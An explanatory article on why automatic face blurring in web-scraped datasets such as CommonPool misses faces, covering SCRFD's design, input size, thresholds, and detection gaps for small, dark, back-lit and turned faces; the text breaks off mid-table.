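# Missed faces in web-scraped image datasets: why automatic blurring leaves people exposed, and what the misses show about bias in face detectors

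## How faces are found and blurred in web-scraped datasets

Automatic face blurring is a privacy measure for image collections too large for people to edit by hand. A program called a face detector marks where faces are in each image, without identifying whose they are, and a second program blurs the marked areas. Any face the detector misses stays as sharp as it was on the original web page.

Google was blurring faces and licence plates in its Street View pictures by 2009, and makers of research datasets later took up the practice. Blurring is useful even in collections that are not about people, because people still appear in them. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) searched the 1.43 million images of the ImageNet challenge, a standard test for programs that recognise objects. Only three of its 1,000 categories describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom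 and baseball player), yet 17% of the images showed at least one face, for example because someone was sitting in a barber's chair or drinking a beer.

Two years later, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, released a collection almost 9,000 times as large. Their CommonPool lists 12.8 billion captioned web images for a competition in which researchers choose which image-caption pairs to keep, train a model on them by a fixed recipe and compare the results. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, reported 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller subsets.

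### One photograph's way through CommonPool

Suppose a local newspaper posted a 3,000-by-2,000-pixel photograph of a youth football team online in 2016, with a line of alt text describing the picture for readers who cannot see it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web, copied the page.

CommonPool's builders extracted every image link with alt text from all of Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and used the alt text as the caption. Removing duplicates left about 88 billion pairs. They tried to download some 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion, including the football team's photograph if the newspaper's server responded. The download program shrank large images to 512 pixels on the longer side, so the team photograph became 512 by 341, and a face 120 pixels wide on the newspaper's site shrank to about 20.

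The builders then ran SCRFD, an open-source face detector from 2021, on an even smaller version of each image. For each face it finds, SCRFD outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the face) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The builders kept every box that scored at least 0.3 and discarded the rest. This cut-off, called the threshold, was the default in SCRFD's own code for drawing boxes on pictures, and the builders judged that it worked well on their images too. A miss is a real, visible face left without a box. If the team photograph shows eleven children and nine of their faces have boxes, the other two are misses.

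Other programs removed pairs with sexual or abusive content, about 19% of the total, and near-copies of the competition's test images. The builders then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remaining 13.1 billion. None of these steps checked for faces, so a photograph was just as likely to be kept if the detector had missed two children's faces in it.

The builders then published a table without images. DataComp licenses the links, captions and metadata for anyone to reuse, while each image keeps its own copyright. The table for the full pool takes up about 3 terabytes, compared with 450 for the images. Each row holds a link, a caption, the image's original size, a hash (a fingerprint of the file, which lets a download program reject an image that has changed since) and the face boxes. An image without boxes has an empty list in that column. In *blip3 ocr 200m*, another dataset with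 a face-box column, the row for a banner about affiliate marketing has an empty list. A portrait whose face SCRFD missed would have the same entry, so the two could not be told apart from that column.

Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. DataComp supplies a script that passes the table to Romain Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021), a program that downloads images in bulk. Many links have since stopped working. When Hong and colleagues tried to download a random 12.8 million rows in April 2025, 21.4% no longer gave an image. Where the link still works, the program blurs the listed boxes and saves the result. The program stores box positions as fractions of the image's width and height, so they fit a copy of any size.

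No detector runs at this stage, so the only faces blurred for later users are those SCRFD detected around the beginning of 2023, even if detectors have improved since. The builders have said they do not plan to update the pool.

*img2dataset* blurs faces only if its settings specify the column that holds the face boxes. DataComp's script does this by default, but Hong and colleagues point out that a user can easily turn the blurring off. This matters to the people shown because the sharp originals are still on the web and the boxes mark where the faces are.

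### What the blur does to the marked area

CommonPool uses the blurring method of Yang and colleagues. It starts from a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, where the weights fall off with distance along a bell curve. A plain blur inside a rectangle would leave a hard edge, which the method avoids in four steps.

1. The program enlarges each box on every side by a tenth of its diagonal. A box 60 pixels wide and 80 high has a diagonal of 100, so it grows to 80 by 100.
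2. It draws a mask, an image of the same size as the photograph, with the value 1 inside the enlarged boxes and 0 everywhere else.
3. It blurs both the photograph and the mask, with a radius of one tenth of the longest diagonal among the boxes in that image.
4. It mixes the sharp and the blurred photograph pixel by pixel. Where the blurred mask has the value m, the new pixel is m × blurred + (1 − m) × original.

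The value of m is close to 1 deep inside a box, where only the blurred version remains, and falls gradually around the edge to 0 far outside, where the photograph is unchanged. Because the program has already enlarged the box, most of this fade lies outside the face.

Blurring a face removes only part of the information in it, while covering it with a grey patch removes all of it. Yang and colleagues tested both and stress that neither formally guarantees privacy, because someone may still recognise a person by their clothes or height. Some people could therefore be identified even if the detector found every face.

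### How to measure a detector

Counting a detector's hits and misses requires a rule for when a box is on a face. The usual rule compares the detector's box with one drawn by a person, using the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If two boxes, each 100 pixels square, are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.67.

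Tests of face detectors commonly count a face as found when the IoU is at least 0.5, which is lenient for blurring. A box shifted sideways by a third of the face's width still passes but leaves a strip of the face outside it, and the enlargement in the first step above covers less than half of that strip.

In a hypothetical example under such a rule, somebody runs a detector at three different thresholds on a collection of photographs with 100 visible faces.

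| Threshold | Boxes kept | On a real face | On something else | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 76 | 4 | 76% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 85 | 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 150 | 90 | 60 | 90% | 60% |

Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds, out of 100 in this example. Precision is the share of its boxes that show a face. Lowering the threshold keeps more boxes, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls because low-scoring boxes are more often wrong. Ten faces in the example have no box at any of the three settings.

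Each threshold gives a different precision and recall, so researchers rank detectors by average precision (AP), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A rough calculation for the table uses a precision of 95% for the first 76 faces, 85% for the next 9, 60% for the next 5 and zero for the 10 that the detector never finds. The average over all 100 faces is about 0.83. AP is useful for comparing detectors, but a dataset builder runs a detector at a single threshold, and the share of faces it finds is the recall at that threshold.

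Recall also depends on whether it is measured per face or per image. CommonPool's builders measured it per image, and counted a photograph with visible faces as a success only if SCRFD had marked all the clearly visible ones. If ten photographs show ten people each and a detector misses one person in each of five photographs, recall is 95% per face but 50% per image. The two kinds of figure can't be compared without conversion.

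### Why a miss costs more than a false box

A false box blurs something other than a face, such as a patch of wall or, quite often, an animal. In 50 ImageNet photographs of gorillas, Yang and colleagues counted 32 false boxes from Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. These errors don't harm anyone's privacy, but a missed face leaves a person visible in every copy of the dataset that still has the image.

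Blurring too much can make models trained on the images less accurate, but the loss appears to be small. Yang and colleagues trained 15 recognition models with and without blurred faces. Blurring reduced the share of images for which the right category was among a model's five best guesses by 0.4 percentage points on average. The loss was much larger for objects on the face, at 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. CommonPool's builders made a similar comparison using SCRFD's boxes, including false ones. With blurring, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 20.9% to 19.6% for one selection of training images and from 28.7% to 28.2% for another.

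Yang and colleagues conclude that a few false boxes are acceptable but misses are undesirable, and CommonPool's builders likewise put recall before precision. This argues for a low threshold. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 finds five more people and adds 45 false boxes, which seems worthwhile if the purpose is privacy. The builders nevertheless kept the default of 0.3. The published table has no boxes for faces that scored below it, so users can't recover them by choosing a lower threshold later.

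### Why people do not check the result

To catch missed faces in ImageNet, Yang and colleagues had people check the detector's output. Rekognition processed the images within a day for at most $1,500. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then corrected the boxes in batches of 50 images. Each batch included three images with known answers and deliberately wrong boxes, and a worker who failed on them twice had to start the batch again. Yang and colleagues added this check partly for fairness, because they expected that a detector alone would probably protect members of majority groups better than others.

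The workers caught some of the faces that Rekognition missed, but not all. In 50 photographs from the volleyball category, which was chosen because its crowds make misses likely, they reduced the number of missed faces from ten to five. Two graduate students later inspected 20 hard categories and found that the workers had reduced misses from 2.15 to 0.95 per 50 images.

Running Rekognition alone on CommonPool would cost about $13 million at the ImageNet price. Hong and colleagues think it plausible that the builders chose SCRFD because it is fast and free, although it did worse than Rekognition in the builders' own comparison. Checking all 12.8 billion images by eye at one second each would take one person about 1,800 working years, and one second is too short to find a small face at the back of a crowd. The builders inspected 3,293 images by eye to test the detector, roughly one in every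 four million.

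## How SCRFD works and why small faces drop out

SCRFD is a family of face detectors from InsightFace, an open-source face-analysis project. Guo, Deng and colleagues designed it to find small faces with little computation (*Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection*, 2021), and InsightFace offers it for edge cameras, kiosks and mobile apps. The number in a model's name is how many billions of multiply-add operations it needs to process an image of 640 by 480 pixels. CommonPool's builders chose SCRFD-10GF, the second largest of the four models in the paper.

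### From pixels to scored boxes

The program first fits each photograph into a square of fixed size, called the input size. A copy of the SCRFD code on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, enlarges or shrinks the image until its longer side fills the square and leaves the rest black. CommonPool's builders padded each image to a square and then resized it, which scales faces by the same amount. The football team's photograph, 512 by 341 pixels after download, becomes 224 by 149 in a square of 224, and padding fills the remaining third or so.

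The square then passes through a convolutional neural network. Each layer slides small filters over a grid of numbers to produce a new grid, called a feature map. SCRFD's network has three parts.

SCRFD's backbone, which does most of the computation, has three convolution layers followed by four stages, labelled C2 to C5 in the paper. Each stage produces a coarser map than the one before, so one cell of a late map summarises a wide patch of the image and loses its fine detail. SCRFD looks for faces on three maps with strides of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, where the stride is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring cells.

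The neck mixes these maps by passing information from the coarse maps to the fine ones along one path and back along another. Each cell on the finest map therefore combines detail about a few pixels with information about their surroundings, such as hair and shoulders. Detecting small faces depends on this context. In *Finding Tiny Faces* (2016), extending a tight face template to include the surroundings improved detection by 18.9% for faces of 25 by 20 pixels, but by only 1.5% for faces ten times as wide and high.

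The head, a short stack of layers, runs over all three maps with the same weights. For every cell it outputs scores and boxes for two anchors, which are reference boxes of fixed size and position. SCRFD's anchors are squares with sides of 16 and 32 pixels at stride 8, 64 and 128 at stride 16, and 256 and 512 at stride 32. SCRFD therefore has to detect small faces on the finest map, the one at stride 8.

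The head describes a box by four distances, from the anchor's centre to the left, top, right and bottom edges, in units of the stride. If an anchor at stride 8 has its centre at x = 80, y = 40, and the head outputs the distances 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the code multiplies them by 8 and gets a box from x = 76 to 84 and from y = 35.2 to 44.8, which fits a face 8 pixels wide. The anchor's size doesn't enter this calculation, so SCRFD can draw a box much smaller than its smallest anchor, which is 16 pixels. Anchor size matters earlier, during training.

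### How training matches anchors to faces

The network trains on photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the faces. For each labelled face, a rule determines which anchors should respond to it. Guo and colleagues use Adaptive Training Sample Selection (ATSS), which other researchers had published in 2020.

1. On each of the three maps, it takes the anchors whose centres lie closest to the centre of the face, usually nine per map.
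2. It calculates the IoU, the overlap measure, between each of these anchors and the labelled box.
3. It adds the mean and the standard deviation of these IoU values, and uses the sum as a cut-off.
4. It keeps the anchors that reach the cut-off and whose centres lie inside the labelled box. These are the positive anchors, from which the network learns what a face looks like.

The moving cut-off in ATSS helps small faces because it drops when all the candidate anchors overlap a face poorly. A face 8 pixels square that lies wholly inside a 16-pixel anchor has an IoU of 64/256, or 0.25, with it. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, no anchor would match this face.

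The last condition in step 4 still excludes some small faces. On the finest map the anchor centres are 8 pixels apart, and the coarser maps add no new positions because the code places centres at multiples of the stride. A square face at least 8 pixels wide therefore always has a centre inside it. A smaller face of width w at a random place has a (w/8)² chance of containing one, which is 56% at 6 pixels and 25% at 4 pixels. Guo and colleagues confirm that extremely tiny faces, such as those under 4 by 4 pixels, match no anchor and play no part in training.

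A face that matches an anchor may still overlap it poorly. If the centre of a 16-pixel face falls midway between four anchor centres, its best IoU with a 16-pixel anchor is 0.39. A 128-pixel face in the same position at stride 16 reaches 0.78. In *Seeing Small Faces from Robust Anchor's Perspective* (2018), Zhu, Tao and colleagues tested two remedies on another anchor-based detector: a smaller stride, and extra anchors shifted between the usual positions. Both increased recall and the overlap between anchors and small faces.

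Guo and colleagues left the feature map with a stride of 4 pixels out of SCRFD to save computation. TinaFace, the strongest detector on the hardest standard test when they began, also places anchors on that map, with sides starting at about 10 pixels. The map accounts for about 68% of TinaFace's computation.

### How training sets the scores

The network improves by reducing two penalties, one for its scores and one for its boxes. The score penalty, Generalised Focal Loss, compares the score s with a target t:

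−|t − s|² × [t × log(s) + (1 − t) × log(1 − s)]

The target t is 0 for a background anchor. For a positive anchor, it is the IoU between the predicted box and the labelled one, so a perfect box should score 1 and a less accurate one should score lower. The squared factor shrinks the penalty when the score is already close to its target. Without it, thousands of easy background anchors would outweigh the few that lie on faces in the loss.

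The box penalty, DIoU loss, is 1 − IoU + d²/c², where d is the distance between the centres of the two boxes and c is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that contains both. If a box doesn't touch the face, IoU is 0 however far away the box is, but the distance term still gives the network a direction in which to move it.

Because the score follows the IoU, small faces should tend to score lower even when the network finds them. A box one pixel too far to the right and one pixel too low has an IoU of 0.95 with a face 80 pixels square, but only 0.62 with a face 8 pixels square.

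### Thresholding and duplicate boxes

After the network runs, the code discards every box that scores below the threshold. Several anchors around one face usually produce a box each, so non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit (0.4 in the copy on Hugging Face), and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

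This step can also discard the box around a real face in a crowd. If two children's faces are each 20 pixels square, and one is partly behind the other and 8 pixels to the side, their boxes have an IoU of 0.43 and only the higher-scoring one survives. The harm here is limited because CommonPool's blurring enlarges the surviving box by almost 3 pixels, which covers about three quarters of the second face.

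### More small faces, and more computation in the early layers

Both ideas in SCRFD's name address the lack of detail in small faces. The first changes the training pictures. Like earlier researchers, Guo and colleagues cut random square patches from each photograph and resized them to 640 by 640 pixels. These patches usually measure 0.3 to 1.0 times the photograph's short edge, and most enlarge the faces or shrink them only slightly. Guo and colleagues extended the range to 2.0 and filled the area beyond the photograph's edges with an average colour.

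In a photograph of 1,024 by 882 pixels, about the average size in the test data, a face 40 pixels wide grows to 97 pixels in the smallest patch. It shrinks to 29 pixels in a patch 1.0 times the short edge, and to about 15 in the largest new patch. With the new patches, the number of positive anchors in one pass through the training data rose from 72,300 to 118,300 for 16-pixel anchors and from 95,900 to 115,100 for 32-pixel anchors.

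The second idea changes how the network divides its computation. Detectors usually use a backbone taken from a whole-image classifier, which spends much of its computation on coarse late stages. To find a better division, Guo and colleagues generated 320 random backbones with equal total computation, trained each for 80 passes through the data, and estimated statistically the range in which the best ones fell. They then used the same method to divide computation between the backbone, neck and head. In the resulting 2.5GF model, around 80% of the backbone's computation is in the early stages, up to C3, where the maps still hold the detail of a small face.

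They measured what each idea contributed to the 2.5GF model by its average precision (AP) on three test sets of rising difficulty.

| Version of the 2.5GF model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.87 | 89.49 | 67.32 |
| With more small faces in training | 93.21 | 91.11 | 74.47 |
| With computation moved (two-step search) | 92.66 | 90.72 | 71.37 |
| With both | 93.78 | 92.16 | 77.87 |

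The gain was 10.55 points on the hard set and less than 2 on the easy set. Changing the training patches contributed more than the new network design. This matters for CommonPool because the detector's ability to find small faces depends largely on the sizes of the faces it was trained on.

### What the published scores measure

The three test sets come from WIDER FACE, the standard collection for training and testing face detectors. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) gathered its 32,203 pictures of 60 kinds of event through search engines and labelled 393,703 faces, about 12 per picture. Half of the faces are between 10 and 50 pixels tall. They graded difficulty by running EdgeBox, a program that proposes regions likely to contain any kind of object. With 8,000 proposals per image, EdgeBox covered on average 92% of the faces at the easy level, 76% at medium and 34% at hard.

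With test images no larger than 640 by 480 pixels, SCRFD-10GF scores an AP of 95.16 on the easy set, 93.87 on the medium set and 83.05 on the hard set. On the hard set, the largest model, SCRFD-34GF, reaches 85.29 and the smallest, SCRFD-0.5GF, reaches 68.51. Even the 10GF model beat TinaFace, which scored 81.43 on the hard set at this image size with about 17 times the computation. New detectors are still often compared with SCRFD, and *Weave Mamba Fusion* (October 2026) does so for a lightweight one.

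The hard set also contains all the easy and medium faces, so SCRFD-10GF must score below 83.05 on the hard faces alone. The smallest faces hardly affect the score, because evaluations leave out faces of 10 pixels or less that Yang, Luo and colleagues found very difficult to recognise and flagged "Ignore".

*Weave Mamba Fusion* reports that SCRFD-0.5GF, a small model, reaches an AP of 98.60 on AFW, an older set of 205 Flickr photographs. AFW has about two faces per photograph, and only 12% of its faces are between 10 and 50 pixels tall. The same model scores 30 points lower on WIDER FACE's hard set, so a detector's headline score is a poor guide to how well blurring will work without the sizes of the test faces.

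Guo and colleagues also measured face sizes in WIDER FACE's validation images after shrinking the longer side to 640 pixels. In the hard set, 78.93% of faces were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, 51.85% were smaller than 16 by 16, and 13.36% were smaller than 8 by 8. SCRFD's anchors and training patches fit this distribution, but CommonPool's builders used much smaller input images.

### CommonPool's input of 224 pixels

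To limit computation, the builders gave SCRFD images of 224 by 224 pixels. The author calculated the figures below from SCRFD's published layout. Each map has one cell per stride in each direction and two anchors per cell, so the finest map has 80 × 80 × 2 anchors for a 640-pixel square and 28 × 28 × 2 for a 224-pixel square.

| Stride | Anchor sides | Anchors at 640 by 640 | Anchors at 224 by 224 |
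|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 and 32 | 12,800 | 1,568 |
| 16 | 64 and 128 | 3,200 | 392 |
| 32 | 256 and 512 | 800 | 98 |
| All | | 16,800 | 2,058 |

Shrinking the square input from 640 to 224 pixels a side cuts its area, and so the number of anchors, to about an eighth. Small faces become harder to detect because they shrink while the anchors and strides stay the same. A face 16 pixels wide in the 224-pixel input, the size of the smallest anchor, was about 37 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image. In a 640-pixel input, the same face would be about 46 pixels wide, between the second and third anchor sizes.

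The football team image was shrunk twice. A child's face was 120 pixels wide on the newspaper's site, 20 after the download program shrank the image, and 9 in SCRFD's input. At that size it covers one or two anchor centres in each direction, so one to four positions on the finest map. In a 640-pixel input it would be 26 pixels wide and cover nine to sixteen positions. Enlarging the stored image to 640 pixels would not restore the detail lost in the download, but it would bring the face into the range of sizes SCRFD was trained on most.

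More than half of the faces in WIDER FACE's hard set are smaller than 16 pixels at an input size of 640, so they would be smaller than 5.6 pixels at 224. At 640, only 13.36% of the set's faces are under 8 pixels.

Most images in CommonPool, unlike those in WIDER FACE, show no face, and its builders report that the majority measure around 224 by 224 pixels after download. Images of that size lose nothing in the resizing, and a face in a portrait is far larger than 16 pixels. SCRFD should therefore miss faces mainly in larger images that show people in the distance or in groups. The audit by Hong and colleagues supports this, as most of the missed faces they confirmed had boxes of less than 400 square pixels. A face 20 pixels square has an area of 400 square pixels, and it shrinks to 9 pixels square if its image was 512 pixels long.

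### Measurements at different input sizes

Guo and colleagues tested SCRFD only at 640 pixels, so its recall at 224 pixels has to be inferred from other detectors. Three tests varied the input size while keeping the type of detector the same.

| Detector and test | Result by input size in pixels |
|---|---|
| TinaFace, WIDER FACE hard set (Guo and colleagues) | AP of 93.0 at 1,650, 91.4 at about 1,024, 81.4 at 640 |
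| YOLOv11 nano, WIDER FACE | Recall of 58.7% at 640, 38.9% at 320, 21.1% at 160 |
| YOLOv5Face nano, one photograph with 51 faces | 50 faces found at full size, 49 at 512, 43 at 256, 40 at 192 |

In the TinaFace result, the score falls faster as images shrink. Going from 1,650 to 1,024 pixels lowered it by less than 2 points, and going on to 640 lowered it by another 10. Other detectors behave the same way. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) lists scores on WIDER FACE before and after resizing to 640 by 480. RetinaFace, an earlier detector that a lot of later work builds on, drops from 91.8 to 64.2 on the hard set but only from 96.9 to 94.9 on the easy set. Some of these drops may have another cause, because the best full-size scores often come from running a detector at several sizes and merging the results, as TinaFace's 93.4 does.

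*The Impact of Image Resolution on Face Detection* (Ömercikoğlu, Yönügül and Erdoğmuş, 2025) reports the test closest to CommonPool's setting. It used YOLOv11, a general object detector retrained for faces, at input sizes that included 160 and 320 pixels, on either side of CommonPool's 224. When the input shrank from 640 to 320 pixels, the detector lost a third of the faces it had found, and at 160 it lost almost half of the rest. Precision also fell, from 85.4% to 62.0%, so a larger share of the boxes were false. The test used a nano model, the smallest kind, and a stronger detector such as SCRFD-10GF would probably find more faces at every size.

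The same study also tested MTCNN, an older detector that does have a hard minimum face size, normally 20 pixels. When the researchers lowered it to 12, recall rose only from 24.4% to 24.9%. Allowing smaller boxes helped little because the detector could not recognise the faces in them.

Plaud and Lisani (2024), in *Two Deep Learning Solutions for Automatic Blurring of Faces in Videos*, blurred faces in six images and counted those that nobody could recognise afterwards. In the images with one, five or six faces, YOLOv5Face missed none at any input size, even 192 pixels. With 18 faces it missed two at 192 pixels and two at 256, and with 51 faces it missed eleven at 192. This small test supports the expectation that CommonPool's small input causes most of its misses in group pictures.

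Plaud and Lisani also trained a different kind of network, which outputs a blurred picture directly and draws no boxes. At 192 pixels, its first version blurred 20 of the 51 faces. A second version, which differed only in how training penalised errors, blurred 45. So an input of about 200 pixels held enough information to locate most of these faces, but the first version failed to use it. There is no comparable result for SCRFD, but this one is a reason not to treat the calculated pixel sizes as an exact prediction of which faces SCRFD will miss.

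A small input can also help with very large faces. A face that fills a 640-pixel picture may exceed SCRFD's largest anchor, which is 512 pixels, but at 128 pixels the same face falls between the 64- and 128-pixel anchors. The code on Hugging Face has an option that runs SCRFD at both sizes and merges the boxes. At 224 pixels no face can be larger than the largest anchor, so close-up portraits should cause little trouble.

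### What the threshold of 0.3 does

The threshold determines which of the 2,058 scored boxes in each image count as faces. CommonPool's builders took their threshold of 0.3 from SCRFD's drawing code. This is lenient compared with the copy of SCRFD on Hugging Face, which uses 0.5 by default. Schyns Lab's *medusa.detect.scrfd*, part of a research toolkit, also combines a threshold of 0.3 with a small input by default, running SCRFD at 224 by 224 pixels.

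Guo and colleagues, who had uses other than privacy in mind, write that real-world systems need a precision above 98% to avoid frequent false alarms. They report that when the threshold is high enough for that, SCRFD-2.5GF's AP on the hard set falls from 77.87 to 53.7. Precision is nearly 1 throughout the remaining part of the curve, so recall must be close to this AP, between about 54% and 55%. With no threshold, recall must be at least 78%, because AP can never exceed the highest recall a detector reaches. Removing the threshold therefore finds at least 23 more of every 100 faces in the hard set, but adds false boxes.

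In the football team's photograph, a clear face in the front row might score 0.8, a smaller one behind it 0.42 and a child half in shadow at the back 0.27 (these scores are invented). CommonPool's threshold keeps the first two boxes and drops the third. Small faces tend to score lower, so a single threshold for all sizes removes more of them than of large faces. Dim light, a turned head or a hand over the mouth can lower a score further. Shrinking the input also lowers scores by making faces smaller, so a threshold of 0.3 is stricter for the same child at 224 pixels than at 640.

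A lower threshold is also less of a problem at 224 pixels than at 640. If one background anchor in 10,000 wrongly passed the threshold, a 640 by 640 input would produce between one and two false boxes per image before duplicates are removed, and a 224 by 224 input would produce one for every five images. The real rate depends on the pictures and the detector, and measurements of YOLOv11 suggest that it is higher at small input sizes.

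No threshold can recover a face if the network produces no usable box for it. If a 4-pixel face produces almost no signal on the finest feature map, the anchors near it score about as low as anchors on a patch of grass, and lowering the threshold enough to keep them would blur the grass too.

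## Why dark, turned, covered and unusual faces are missed

A detector can also miss large faces that are dark, turned away, partly covered, blurred or unlike those in its training data. Sometimes the picture has lost the detail the detector needs. In other cases the detail is there, but the training data had few similar examples, so better training could help.

### Darkness

A digital photograph usually stores brightness in 256 levels. A face in a dim scene takes up only a few of the lowest levels, so the shadows around the eyes and nose differ very little from the surrounding skin. The camera's sensor also adds random noise, which makes up a larger share of the signal in low light. JPEG, the usual format for photographs on the web, then compresses the picture by splitting it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounding off weak variations inside each block, which can erase faint features.

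The standard test for detecting faces in the dark is DARK FACE, a set of 10,000 labelled photographs of dark scenes introduced by *UG2+ Track 2* (2019). *HLA-Face* (Wang, Yang and Liu, 2021) used it to test detectors trained on WIDER FACE, including DSFD, a strong detector from 2019 that scores over 90% on WIDER FACE itself.

| Detector and treatment | AP on DARK FACE |
|---|---|
| RetinaFace, original photographs | 8.6 |
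| DSFD, original photographs | 16.1 |
| DSFD, after brightening with KinD | 15.8 |
| DSFD, after brightening with Zero-DCE | 41.3 |
| DSFD, after further training on labelled dark faces | 46.0 |

Most faces in DARK FACE cover less than 300 square pixels, about 17 by 17, so the low scores reflect small size as well as darkness. But brightening the images with Zero-DCE alone added 25 points without changing the size of the faces, so the dark files already contained much of the detail DSFD needed, at brightness levels it could not use.

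Zero-DCE brightens an image by replacing each brightness value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with x + A·x·(1 − x), and repeating this several times. A small network sets the strength A for each pixel. With A = 1, four rounds raise a value of 0.05 to 0.56 and a value of 0.06 to 0.63. The gap between the two grows from 0.01 to 0.07, whether it came from a cheekbone or from sensor noise. Brightening moves a face into the range the detector was trained on, but it also makes the noise stronger.

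Removing noise can make detection worse. Wang and colleagues attribute KinD's poor result to excessive smoothing, which blurs edges. Wen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-DACE++*, tested two versions of their brightening program with RetinaFace. The version with a noise-removal step scored better on a separate image-quality test, but its AP on DARK FACE was 33.4, against 39.5 for the version without it.

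Even when a detector finds a dark face, it may place the box badly. The AP of 39.5 was measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It was 66.6 at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.9 at 0.75. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) also reports a large drop with another detector, YOLOv8, when the required IoU rises to 0.7. Two boxes of equal size with an IoU of 0.25 overlap across only 40% of each box, so blurring the detector's box can leave part of the face sharp.

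How much brightening helps depends on the detector. In *From Enhancement to Understanding* (2025), an older detector, YOLOv3, scored 10.8 on the original photographs and at most 16.9 with any of the brightening methods. These studies did not test SCRFD, but it was trained on the same WIDER FACE photographs as DSFD and RetinaFace.

### Exposure and skin that reflects less light

A face can also be dark in a photograph taken in daylight. A camera sets its exposure by measuring the light in a scene, so it lets in less light when there is a bright window or sky behind a person, which darkens the face. *Personalized Exposure Control Using Adaptive Metering and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that users may have to change the camera's settings for such back-lit scenes. Some phones set the exposure for the faces they detect, but this presumably doesn't help when the phone fails to detect a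 face.

Underexposure removes more detail from darker skin because darker skin reflects less light. *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports colour-meter readings from more than 1,000 volunteers. Their facial skin ranged from 23 to 66 on a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The darkest skin therefore reflected about 4% of light and the lightest about 35%, according to the formula ((lightness + 16) / 116)³.

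Suppose one side of each face receives half as much light as the other. With standard brightness encoding and good exposure, the two sides differ by about 43 of the 256 brightness levels on the lightest face and by 16 on the darkest. If a bright window makes the camera admit only a quarter as much light, the differences shrink to 23 and 8 levels. The same noise and compression then do more damage to the darker face.

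In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) used an international standard's quality measures for face images to score photographs labelled by skin tone on the ten-tone Monk scale. Most scores hardly differed between tones, but those for mean brightness and dynamic range (the spread between dark and light) were lower for darker skin.

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured how much brightness varies within a face by averaging how far its skin pixels are from the face's mean brightness. In 127,319 photographs resembling mugshots, the average was about 35 brightness levels for well-exposed faces, 24 for the most underexposed and 25 to 27 for the most overexposed, so both too little and too much light remove detail. Underexposure was much more common among African-American people in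 the collection, and overexposure among white people. They studied programs that match faces to identities, but face detectors depend on the same differences in brightness.

Part of the problem is how manufacturers designed cameras and film. According to *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020), Kodak's reference card for colour balance showed white women until the 1990s, and colour film often lost the features of darker faces. Scans of such prints are now on the web. Vemury and Sirotin found gaps in modern calibration charts too. The darkest skin-coloured patch on one classic chart has a lightness of 36, well above that of the darkest skin they measured.

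Better cameras reduce the effect of skin tone. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, tested 11 commercial face-capture systems with 363 people. Darker skin was associated with slower and less accurate results, but the effect on accuracy was almost negligible in the best system. In later DHS tests, according to Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023), most errors came from the cameras, and some systems had trouble exposing darker skin correctly.

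Misses also depend on the detector. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) ran three free detectors on 622 photographs from a self-service kiosk. For two of the detectors, they estimated how likely a miss was for different people, holding other factors constant.

| Detector | Lightest skin | Darkest skin | Bare head | Head covering |
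|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's Haar cascade | 0.28% | 24.34% | 1.79% | 7.27% |
| Dlib's frontal detector | 0.32% | 5.91% | 1.03% | 7.94% |

The third detector, a neural network, missed nobody in the same photographs. The Haar cascade dates from the early 2000s and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as those covering the eyes and cheeks, so it depends on contrast. On carefully lit identity photographs of the same volunteers, it missed only 0.32% of faces overall, and the other two detectors missed none. Darker skin therefore led to misses only when an older detector was used on the kiosk's pictures. SCRFD is also a neural network, but kiosk photographs show one person standing close to the camera, so the perfect result is weak evidence about the detection of distant faces on the web.

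A dark face in a web photograph is also weak evidence that the person has dark skin. Howard, Sirotin and Tipton (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared skin lightness estimated from photographs with colour-meter readings. The estimates became less variable only with tighter control of the camera, background and surroundings.

### Turned heads

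In a side view, one eye and half of the mouth are hidden, and the nose appears as an outline against the background instead of a shape in the middle of the face. A network trained mostly on faces seen from the front therefore detects fewer of the patterns it has learned.

Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, using 288 faces in 200 web photographs. They counted a face as found if the detector's box and their own had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.6.

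| View of the face | MTCNN | BlazeFace | DSFD | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 66% | 54% | 93% | 82% |
| Half turned | 62% | 44% | 93% | 86% |
| Profile | 36% | 20% | 80% | 76% |

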